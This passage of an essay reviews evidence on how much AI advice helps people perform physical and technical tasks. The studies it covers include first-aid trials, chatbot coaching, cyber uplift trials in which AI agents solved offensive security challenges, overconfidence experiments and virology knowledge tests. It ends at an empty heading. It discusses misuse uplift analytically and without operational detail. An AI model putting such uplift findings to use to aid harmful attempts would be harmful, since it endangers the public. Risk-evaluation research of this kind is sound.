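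More than half of the people with cards or audio did not use them as intended. The trial therefore shows how much these aids help people who are in a hurry and may ignore them. It can't show how much they would help someone who followed every step, which a person working at home over several days would have time to do.

The researchers then gave the course to everyone who had not yet taken it, and retested 303 people three to nine months later. Of these, 54.5% could apply the tourniquet correctly. People retested later in that period did no worse than those retested earlier, so most of the loss probably came in the first three months. About a third of the participants never returned for the retest, and if those who returned were keener, the true figure is lower. Even so, people relying on their memory of a one-hour lesson did more than twice as well as people using the audio kit.

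Other written aids have worked better. *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets* (Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten simulation trials with 1,869 laypeople, including the stadium trial. The table shows how often people succeeded with the most common type of tourniquet.

| Help | Correct applications in different trials |
|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Cards, audio or manufacturer's instructions during the task | 22–70% |
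| Video or short online lesson | 50–75% |
| Course in person | 88–92% |

Results for instructions given during the task vary widely, partly because the trials used different mannequins. A model of a leg amputated below the knee, for example, may make the right position easier to guess than a full-body mannequin does. Two of the three trials that compared an aid directly with no aid found a significant benefit, so the stadium result does not show that printed instructions are ineffective in general. Three of the trials, including the one at the stadium, did not test the earlier step of recognizing an injury that needs a tourniquet.

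### A voice on the telephone

Since at least the early 1980s, emergency dispatchers have talked callers through CPR, the chest compressions that keep blood moving after a heart stops. A dispatcher is more like a chatbot than a flashcard is, because she can ask questions and repeat instructions.

Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*, reviewed 14 studies covering about 661,000 cardiac arrests. In the four studies that followed patients until they left the hospital, a median of 7.0% survived with good brain function when a dispatcher had guided the bystander through CPR, compared with 7.5% when bystanders had started CPR on their own and 4.4% when nobody had given it. In three other studies, which checked patients after a month, the figures were 3.1%, 5.7% and 2.5%, so survival at that point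 was only slightly higher with guided CPR than with no CPR.

All of the studies were observational, so the groups differed in more than the guidance. Bystanders who start CPR on their own have often had training and begin sooner, and without CPR each minute before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 7–10%. This makes guidance look less effective than it is. But the guided group includes only callers who performed CPR, which makes guidance look more effective. Dispatchers' instructions led to CPR in a median of 70% of attempts, and the other callers were left out of that group. The flashcards would also have looked better if Goralnick and colleagues had counted only the people who used them properly.

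Guidance probably does help, perhaps because of the nature of the task. CPR is mostly one repeated movement, and imperfect compressions still move some blood, whereas a tourniquet that is slightly too loose counts as a failure. Eberhard and colleagues note that in simulations guided CPR rarely meets the guidelines but may be about as good as a trained bystander's. If tolerance for imperfect attempts is the reason, guided performance should be best on tasks where a mediocre attempt still achieves something.

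Dispatchers may help more over video, where they can see that a caller is pushing too slowly and tell her so. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* pooled two clinical studies in which 22.3% of patients survived to leave the hospital after video guidance, against 10.7% after audio alone. The size of the gap differed between the two studies, and callers who can manage a video call may be better able to help anyway. In simulations, where differences between callers matter less, compressions averaged 108 a minute with video and 91 with audio. The recommended rate is 100 to 120.

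### Chatbots as first aid coaches

Most research on AI and first aid evaluates the advice without testing how well people follow it. In 2023, Mass General Brigham's *Study finds limitations to CPR directions given by artificial intelligence voice assistants* reported that the CPR directions from assistants such as Alexa and Siri were often irrelevant or inconsistent. Birkun's *Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (2025) reviewed 19 studies of AI advice to laypeople. Seventeen reported flaws, most often incomplete or inaccurate instructions, and only one tested a spoken conversation.

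Newer systems give better advice. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five written emergencies. Both models identified the problem every time, but GPT-4o's first aid advice scored only 1.5 out of 2. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a 2026 study in which general-purpose models covered 90% of the essential steps of CPR and 70% of the more advanced ones. The researchers then built a specialized coach, ChatCPR, and compared it with the 911 dispatchers in recordings of 12 real calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the essential steps and 99% of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers covered 85% and 63%.

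No one in that study performed chest compressions, and the most complete advice may not be the most useful. In a randomized simulation, *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* found that a simplified script helped untrained students recognize a cardiac arrest and start compressions sooner. A checklist that awards a point for every step mentioned could score a shorter script lower, even if people act on it faster.

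In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people with no first aid training to treat a mannequin that was pumping fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. ChatGPT played an emergency dispatcher and spoke to them aloud. Evaluators scored the treatment from 1 to 5. Only five people scored 3 or higher, which meant they had controlled the bleeding.

The 20 who failed had heard mostly the same instructions as the five who succeeded. ChatGPT told 24 of the 25 to press on the wound and 23 to use a cloth, so most failures came from people who had been told the main steps but left one out or did it badly. It told only 18 to keep pressing. When one woman reported that the bleeding wasn't slowing, ChatGPT told her to continue pressing firmly, but it couldn't detect how hard she was pressing. She could have asked what she might be doing wrong, but participants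 seldom asked ChatGPT anything. Those who failed trusted it about as much as those who succeeded.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped, and the sessions took place in early 2024 with a model that is now very old. A current model might give better instructions, but it would still need information about what the person's hands were doing. A phone camera could supply some of that. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* describes a Korean smartphone tool that uses video to estimate hand position and the depth and number of compressions, as long as the camera stays still.

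### When the help goes away

A bystander who stops the bleeding has done enough, even if she can't remember how a week later, but an employer or a surgical teacher wants the skill to last. Few studies of AI have checked what people can still do once the help is gone, and the most direct ones concern work at a computer.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 573 management consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. Each consultant was given two of three data science tasks (coding, statistics and prediction), with 90 minutes for each. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could help with but couldn't solve alone. One group had ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it, while the other had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers,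 and other public resources.

The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well on the coding and statistics tasks as professional data scientists working without AI. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

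The comparison is apt, but the trial doesn't prove that the ChatGPT users learned nothing. The other group spent the same time on the same problems and may also have learned from them, so the result shows only that the ChatGPT users did much better work without gaining detectably more knowledge. Nobody learns much data science in three hours. The questions also tested what people knew, so a consultant who failed them might still have been able to write a similar program a second time.

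Brosch, Langer and colleagues found a more hopeful result in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a study of 673 German IT apprentices in their final year. Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, partly because apprentices attempted work they would otherwise have left blank. Right after each task, the apprentices answered four questions about it without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks. The comparison group had no internet access, so the gains include whatever an ordinary search would have given them.

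The apprentices may have kept more because they knew more to begin with. Brosch and colleagues cite a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' work the most while they were using it, but only senior lawyers did better afterward without it. How people use the AI also matters. In another experiment they cite, software engineers who handed whole tasks to an AI system finished faster but learned less. Neither the consultants nor the apprentices took a retention test, so neither trial shows what they retained.

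Manual work may follow a different pattern. ChatGPT can write a consultant's program for her, but a student who follows its written steps to tie a knot still makes every movement herself, so she gets some practice. She might not retain the parts the chatbot handled, such as which thread to use, what to do next and why the last attempt failed. A month later, she could have steadier hands but still be unable to complete the procedure alone.

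There is little direct evidence for that prediction. The stadium trial can't test it, because everyone who had used cards or audio took the course before the retest. An inexpensive trial could teach two groups the same knot, one with a chatbot and one with a printed guide, and retest both a month later with nothing to consult. If the chatbot group tied the knot equally well but chose the wrong thread more often, the exoskeleton comparison would apply only to the decisions.

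### When the machine does the task

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest between two randomly assigned teams of four Anthropic employees, none with much experience of robots. Each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They steered it first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they wrote, and finally had to make it find and retrieve the ball on its own. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the other had only the internet.

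The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, for which the internet offered several methods and some false information. The other team believed one of the false claims, abandoned the easiest method and stayed stuck until the organizers gave them a hint. So Claude's main contribution was sorting good information from bad, which text should be able to help with.

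Claude's help didn't prevent mistakes in using the equipment. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five meters away, and an organizer had to grab the robot. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the software, which fits what happened to the consultants.

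One contest between two teams is very weak evidence. Anthropic adds that its staff use Claude every day, so losing access to it probably disoriented them, and people less used to AI would show a smaller gap. The comparison with what came next is more informative. Before the contest, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot.

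In the project's second phase, less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 and almost no human help. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The four tasks that both human teams had finished had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three runs.

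The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People using the controller had managed, with some practice, to nudge the ball back gently, because they could see it drift and adjust the next push. No human team had managed to program the robot to do this by itself either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. The model had the most trouble with quick adjustment, which is also the part of the task that written advice does least to teach a person.

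The change was larger in computer security, which requires no manual skill. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomized trial at RAND, an American research organization, for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three multi-stage security challenges, half of them with advice from leading AI models. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI.

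On the easiest challenge, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. With groups of this size, chance could explain the difference. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, to distinguish it from help with carrying out the whole task. The models' safeguards also limited the gains, since half the people with AI had at least one request refused.

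Within a month of that study's publication, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to AI agents, which act on a computer themselves instead of advising a person. With little guidance, agents running on models available in April 2026 solved each challenge in less than an hour. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours.

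Both the models and the way people used them changed between the two studies, so the studies can't show which change mattered more. The challenges also had no defenders who might notice and respond to an intruder, and AI may help defenders too. But the first study's finding that AI gave novices little help was outdated almost as soon as it appeared, because the study tested people who had to do the work themselves, and a novice who can hand the work to an agent no longer needs the skill it measured.

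### Which result matters for misuse

The lack of retained skill that Wiles and colleagues found is a problem for an employer who wants trained staff, but it is little reassurance about misuse. Someone who wants to do harm once can use a chatbot throughout and doesn't need to remember how afterward, so a test without the chatbot would understate the risk.

Retained skill matters if the help might stop. A person who depends on a company's model loses its help if the model refuses or the company closes her account, and her requests may reveal what she is doing. Someone who has learned the skill can carry on without the model. AI companies can therefore intervene when people depend on their models, but not when someone has downloaded the model to her own computer.

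A low success rate can also be misleading, because people can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a potter's difficult new glaze comes out well 5% of the time, and good advice doubles that to 10%.

| Attempts | Without advice | With advice | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
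| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

The potter who fails 95% of the time will probably succeed within 20 attempts even without advice. With more attempts, the risk ratio falls toward 1, and the advice mainly saves her time, since she needs 10 attempts on average instead of 20. For a task that someone needs to do only once, evaluators should therefore measure both how many people succeed and how long their first success takes.

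Real attempts are seldom independent, because the same undetected fault can make all of them fail. A potter who misreads her kiln's temperature will fail on the fiftieth attempt for the same reason as on the first, and the British group that copied a working laser never learned why its copy failed. Advice that finds such a fault gives later attempts a good chance of success, so the average gain per attempt would understate its value. Attempts also take time and materials, and someone doing something illegal risks discovery with each one.

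The formula is also easy to apply to the wrong figure. Hong and colleagues let participants attempt each task as often as they liked, so the completion rate of about 5% for the core sequence already includes many repeated attempts. Using it as the chance of success on a single attempt would greatly exaggerate how many people would eventually succeed.

Long procedures are less likely to succeed because every stage has to work. If a task has ten stages and each goes right 80% of the time, the whole task works about 11% of the time. Advice that raises every stage to 90% raises this to 35%, but advice that makes the first three stages certain and does nothing for the others raises it only to 21%. The RAND novices improved mostly in the early stages, which may partly explain why the advice helped so few additional novices finish. People can repeat a stage if they see that it has failed, so the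 stages that limit them most are those that fail without any visible sign.

For tasks that a computer can carry out, automation now matters most, and a trial with people can miss it completely. For physical tasks, guided performance matters more for now, since most equipment still needs a person to handle it. An AI system may make more and more of the decisions while the person does the physical work, as the callers did with the dispatchers. In an early version of that arrangement, the bleeding study by Grace and colleagues, ChatGPT guided participants through a task that takes little more than a cloth and steady pressure, and four out of five failed.

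## Confidence that outruns ability

In the bleeding study by Grace and colleagues, people who failed trusted ChatGPT about as much as people who succeeded. Trust in an adviser is different from self-confidence, but it raises a similar worry that AI advice makes people feel capable when they aren't.

A student is well calibrated about her surgical knots if, of the knots she gives a 70% chance of holding, about 70% hold. If only half of them hold, she is overconfident. Even a well-calibrated student may be unable to tell her good knots from her bad ones. If she gives every knot a 50% chance and half hold, she is right on average but doesn't know which to retie.

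False confidence is a mistake about the chance of success, but willingness to try also depends on how valuable success would be and how much harm failure would do. A student who expects one knot in ten to hold is right to practice on fabric, where a failure wastes a few seconds, but not on a patient. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) acknowledge that extra confidence may encourage people to try things they would otherwise avoid. They worry more that it leads people to set aside too little time for practice or to rush into something risky.

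### Watching someone else do it

Kardas and O'Brien ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, people imagined having one try at pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes and rated their chances from 1 (none) to 7 (certain). Those who had watched a five-second video of the trick once averaged 3.12. Those who had watched it 20 times in a row averaged 3.91, still just below the middle of the scale.

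The next three experiments compared predictions with results. People watched a short video of someone throwing a dart into the bull's-eye, doing the moonwalk, or playing a computer game in which the player traces a path with reversed controls. Again, some saw the video once and others 20 times. In the dart experiment, some people predicted a score and others threw. In the other two, each person predicted their score and then made one attempt.

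| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

People who had watched 20 times expected to do better every time, but the small differences in actual scores were no larger than chance would produce.

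Kardas and O'Brien ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they cropped the tablecloth video to show the dishes but not the man's hands, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more. So viewers seem to gain confidence from seeing and following the steps, without learning how the steps feel. In the last experiment, museum visitors watched a juggler 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them, and their average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.23 on a seven-point scale. Writing out an explanation of the juggling or reading the pins' weight and dimensions barely changed people's ratings.

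These experiments measured a single attempt, made right after watching a clip of a few seconds. They don't show that watching is useless for someone who goes on to practice, and Kardas and O'Brien suggest that heavy viewers might learn faster later. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, golfers who only watched putting improved over three days.

### Landing a plane

In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) tested this illusion with flying a plane, which most people know takes training. They asked people to imagine being on a small commuter plane with an incapacitated pilot and nobody else on board. Some first watched a silent video, almost four minutes long, of pilots landing a plane. The camera was behind the pilots, so viewers couldn't see what their hands were doing. A retired airline pilot who had trained others called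 the video "100% useless" as instruction.

In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had watched the video rated their confidence that they could land a plane without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who had not. A second experiment, with 582 people, found a smaller gap of 34 to 29. Both groups in both experiments agreed that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, but they did not apply this to themselves.

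Much of the overconfidence existed before the video. An experienced pilot put the real chance of survival at 10–15%, so if he was right, people who had not watched the video were already overestimating by about 15 points. Individual answers also varied widely around the averages, and the most common answer in the first experiment was 0.

The effect also depended on the order of the questions. Each person answered one question about landing without dying and another about landing as well as a pilot could. In the second experiment, the video raised confidence only among people who answered the easier question first. Among those who answered the pilot question first, confidence in landing without dying was about 30 with the video and 29 without it. Jordan and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. *Semantic context produces overconfidence in one's ability to perform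 highly specialised skills*, a thesis that extends the work, covers 11 experiments with 3,529 people and finds that confidence in understanding a foreign language can rise in the same way.

These experiments show that a person's stated confidence can shift by several points after a few minutes of irrelevant video. Nobody flew anything, even in a simulator, so the experiments leave open whether people would act on that confidence.

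### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Reading an explanation can have a similar effect on what people think they know. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, then rated themselves better able to explain other topics they had not looked up. They concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads.

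Searching the internet seems to raise people's confidence in their ability to explain things, beyond the effect of what they read. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

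Asking a chatbot is much like searching, so it could plausibly blur the same boundary. But these experiments measured whether people felt able to explain something, which is very different from feeling able to do it. A person can overrate her understanding of zippers and still judge fairly well whether she could repair one.

### Better scores, and the same overestimate

The most direct evidence on AI comes from written problems. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. Participants got 13.0 right on average but believed they had got 16.5. A much larger group in an earlier study answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5.

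The participants also overestimated how much ChatGPT had helped. They guessed they would have scored 11.6 without it, which implies a gain of about five points, but the comparison with the earlier group suggests a gain of 3.5. People who said they knew more about the technology overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

The second experiment changes the interpretation because it had its own group without AI. All participants could also earn a small bonus for guessing their own score accurately.

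| Group | People | Score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of their scores by 3.5, so it left them about as overconfident as people working alone. Both groups were only slightly better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The groups may not be perfectly comparable, since the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too fast. Even so, the result doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release about this research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because people who worked without AI overestimated theirs too.

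*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether people judge their own performance more accurately when they can see how a model reached its answer. The 559 participants answered ten similar questions with an AI system that showed only its answer, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or its full reasoning followed by the answer. They overestimated their scores by 1.7 points with the answer alone, 2.0 with the summary and 2.4 with the full reasoning. Those who saw the full reasoning also got fewer questions right, but they used a different, smaller model, so the display may not be the cause.

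They also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers turned into a Brier score. For one answer, with confidence written as a number from 0 to 1, this is

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is the average over all the answers, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The three groups averaged 0.29, 0.30 and 0.34, so a typical participant would have done better by claiming to have no idea.

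That is a poor result, but the researchers had picked questions on which each model, working alone, got only five out of ten right. A person used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would be overconfident on such a set even if her trust were reasonable elsewhere. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

There is stronger evidence that AI misleads people about what they have learned. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect* cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with ChatGPT did 48% better on math practice problems, then 17% worse than a comparison group on an exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who had practiced with unrestricted access did not notice that their performance had declined. Their practice had gone well, and they had no reason to distinguish their own work from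 the model's.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. On simple tasks, people expected a chatbot to save time, but it slowed them down. After using it, they overestimated the savings even more and were more likely to use it again.

### Whether AI guidance mostly adds false confidence

On the logic questions, participants' scores rose about as much as their confidence, so they remained as overconfident as they had been at the start. For manual work, the claim that confidence outruns ability rests mainly on analogy with the experiments on watching, and the analogy is weak in several places.

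In Kardas and O'Brien's first experiment, one group read written instructions for the tablecloth trick. Reading them for a minute instead of five seconds raised people's ratings of their own ability only from 3.01 to 3.14, a difference that chance could easily explain. People with instructions did rate themselves higher than people who had nothing to read, whose ratings were about 2.5, but their extra confidence may have been justified. Spending more time with text seems less likely to make people feel more capable than spending more time with video, though Kardas and O'Brien suggest that very vivid text might have the same effect as video.

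Unlike a video, a chatbot can ask what equipment the learner has, tell her that most beginners fail and suggest a small test first. If the finding about question order holds up, asking her to compare herself with a professional might lower her confidence. A chatbot can also raise her confidence by answering every question so smoothly that nothing seems difficult. Nobody has compared how these styles of advice affect people's confidence in a physical task.

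Interactive help can make people optimistic. Carim Junior, Campbell and colleagues at Griffith University cite survey results in which about a third of adults, and nearly half of men, thought they could safely land a passenger aircraft with guidance from air traffic control. A controller's instructions would surely help more than a silent video, so some of that extra confidence would be justified, though the survey can't show how much.

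Physical experience also tends to correct overconfidence. After trying the moonwalk once, 58% of those who had watched it 20 times said they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched it once. The museum visitors lowered their ratings after just holding the pins. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI users' belief that the models were helping fell over several weeks of laboratory work.

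This correction requires a failure that the learner can see. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the people who demonstrated tasks to robots never saw one. A similar lack of feedback may explain why using a chatbot did not improve people's estimates of the time it saved. They did each task only one way, so they never saw how long the other way would have taken.

The evidence that confidence outruns ability is thinnest for manual tasks. Kardas and O'Brien measured predicted and actual performance in the same people, but without AI. Fernandes and colleagues measured both with AI, but on written questions. Grace and colleagues watched people do manual work under ChatGPT's guidance, but asked how much they trusted it, not how well they expected to do. Hong and colleagues collected both self-ratings and hands-on results, but from people who had already spent weeks on the work.

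False confidence is most likely before the work begins, so a study could detect it by asking people to estimate their chance of success just before the first attempt and again after it. Judging from the moonwalk and the pins, a chatbot would most likely leave beginners somewhat overconfident, and their first visible failures would remove much of the excess confidence. This is a guess based on other tasks.

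### What overconfidence does to risk

If AI advice did make people overconfident about something dangerous, it could increase or reduce the danger. An overconfident person may prepare too little and fail. She may also decide she doesn't need an expert, which Kardas and O'Brien think happens in cooking and home repair. For a hard task, that decision would usually hurt her chances. Others may also notice her failure and stop her.

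But she may also try something she would otherwise have left alone. Jordan and colleagues describe research suggesting that overconfident people think more about the benefits of success than the downsides, choose harder goals and persist longer, and sometimes succeed as a result. Her failures may also hurt people. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that fans of extreme sports might copy what they have watched and get badly hurt.

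An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose 1,000 people want to sail alone across a wide strait. Twenty try, each with a 5% chance of success, so on average one succeeds and 19 need rescuing. A chatbot then makes the crossing seem easier without making anyone a better sailor, and another 80 people set out, each with a 1% chance of success.

| Situation | People who try | Expected successes | Expected rescues |
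|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 20 | 1.0 | 19 |
| More people try | 100 | 1.8 | 98 |
| More people try, and everyone prepares less, halving their chances | 100 | 0.9 | 99 |

Successes rise or fall depending on how much preparation worsens, but rescues increase fivefold in both cases. Overconfidence therefore matters more to someone worried mainly about accidents than to someone worried only about successful attempts. These results could also change if early rescues scared off other sailors, or if some of those who failed learned from it and came back better prepared.

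Most uplift trials can't show whether AI leads more people to attempt a task. Their organizers recruit people, assign them the task and often pay them, so the number who try is fixed in advance. Because these trials measure only each participant's chance of success, they could show no uplift even if AI doubled the number of people trying outside the trial.

Nobody has published evidence that AI advice makes people more likely to attempt serious harm, or that it makes those who attempt it careless, so both ideas are conjecture. The experiments on watching recorded what people predicted, not what they chose to do. The closest behavioral evidence is the increased use of chatbots in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, but choosing a chatbot for a simple task is a much smaller decision than attempting serious harm.

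Good calibration can also increase risk. Someone with bad intentions who knew exactly what she couldn't do would waste less time, look for help with the right things and give herself away less often. An honest warning that a plan won't work could make her give up or lead her to a better plan. Which is more likely would depend on how determined she was and whether the AI system would help her with the better plan.

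People who assess risks can also misjudge difficulty. In experiments that Wald (2020) presented on a research poster, people who had watched a successful performance 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once. Trying the task themselves made them more lenient. An evaluator who reads a model's fluent instructions but never attempts the work might overestimate how far a novice would get with them, just as the viewers overestimated themselves.

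## What knowledge tests and planning exercises measure

Much of the published evidence about AI and dangerous skills comes from knowledge tests, in which people or models answer questions in words or by choosing from options, and planning exercises, in which people write out how they would do something and experts grade the result. Both are quicker and cheaper than hands-on trials, in which participants do the physical task and researchers measure the outcome. But neither involves handling equipment, so the results are evidence of physical ability only if several further assumptions hold.

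### How a knowledge test works

Developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people or models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025, with 322 questions according to eWeek, a technology news site. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* says the test's writers wanted practical questions whose answers nobody could find online, and that many of the questions draw on tacit knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full version described in that report has 279 questions, but Beam's score covers only the 107 that need no image.

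Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The best model in 2025 outscored 94% of them. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in September 2026, scored 58%.

The scoring makes these figures look lower, and the gap between them wider, than a simple right-or-wrong test would. Each question comes with several statements, and a person gets credit only if she selects all the true ones and none of the false ones.

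| Chance of being right about each statement | Chance of getting the whole question right |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 90% | 59% |

On these assumptions, the experts judged roughly three in four statements correctly and the model about nine in ten. The model is still clearly better, but "almost three times the experts' score" exaggerates its lead. However, strict scoring suits work where a single mistake ruins the result.

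A written question can test only know-how that someone has put into words or a picture. In Collins's terms, it covers relational tacit knowledge, such as where to put the capacitor, but not somatic tacit knowledge. The question's writer has also already picked out the details that matter. A beginner at a bench has to do that herself, and the novices who can't are the ones who most need help. BioBasicsBench comes closer to that situation because its evidence is raw and ambiguous, but professionals still chose what to record.

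Knowledge tests are therefore better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A low score is reassuring because a model that knows little about laboratory troubleshooting can't be much help with it. A high score removes that reassurance without showing that the model is dangerous. Anthropic treats a score as notable once a model matches the experts' average, and its models now score more than twice that average. The Beam report says the test behind its own high score measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

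Small differences between models' scores mean even less. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, the ranking of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 had scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 56% on the old version, but on the new one Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%.

### Novices who take the test with a model

A model's own score doesn't show how well a person could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) tested people's performance with eight sets of biology tasks, including 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test.

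Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one long coding or problem-solving task each, either with AI or without. The AI users could consult several leading models of 2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

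Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, with an overall odds ratio of 4.16. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. If each question had five statements, the novices without AI judged about 55% of the statements correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Experts had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. Novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on a test about handling human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half. The results show that novices with AI and more time can match experts without either, but they are little evidence of who would do better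 under equal conditions. Experts with AI might have scored higher than both groups.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost double the result for novices who could consult it. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. But some participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

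AI didn't help on one long design task, in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search, which is where a model would have saved the most effort. That explanation fits the Project Fetch contest, in which Claude helped mainly by sorting good information from bad. The result is weak evidence, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left part of the question out of the instructions.

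The written results all come from the same ten people, so they may partly reflect how those ten happened to use a chatbot.

### Confidence during the test

Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. Those with AI were more confident at every point on every test. Their scores also rose over time on most tests, while the internet group's hardly changed. So for most tasks the extra confidence had some basis, and continuing to question a model was worthwhile. On the design task, the AI group's performance fell slightly over time.

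Both groups were badly overconfident. Among people who said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average, and the internet group, which had no AI, scored about 35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved calibration, because AI users scored higher than the internet group at every confidence level above 40%.

However, the AI group's confidence ratings were bunched between 90 and 100, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is very wide, while the internet group's were spread out. A person using AI can be better calibrated than others who are equally sure and still have a wider gap than she would have had without AI, because she is sure more often. The strict scoring exaggerates this gap, since someone who is right about five statements out of six gets no credit.

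### Early planning exercises

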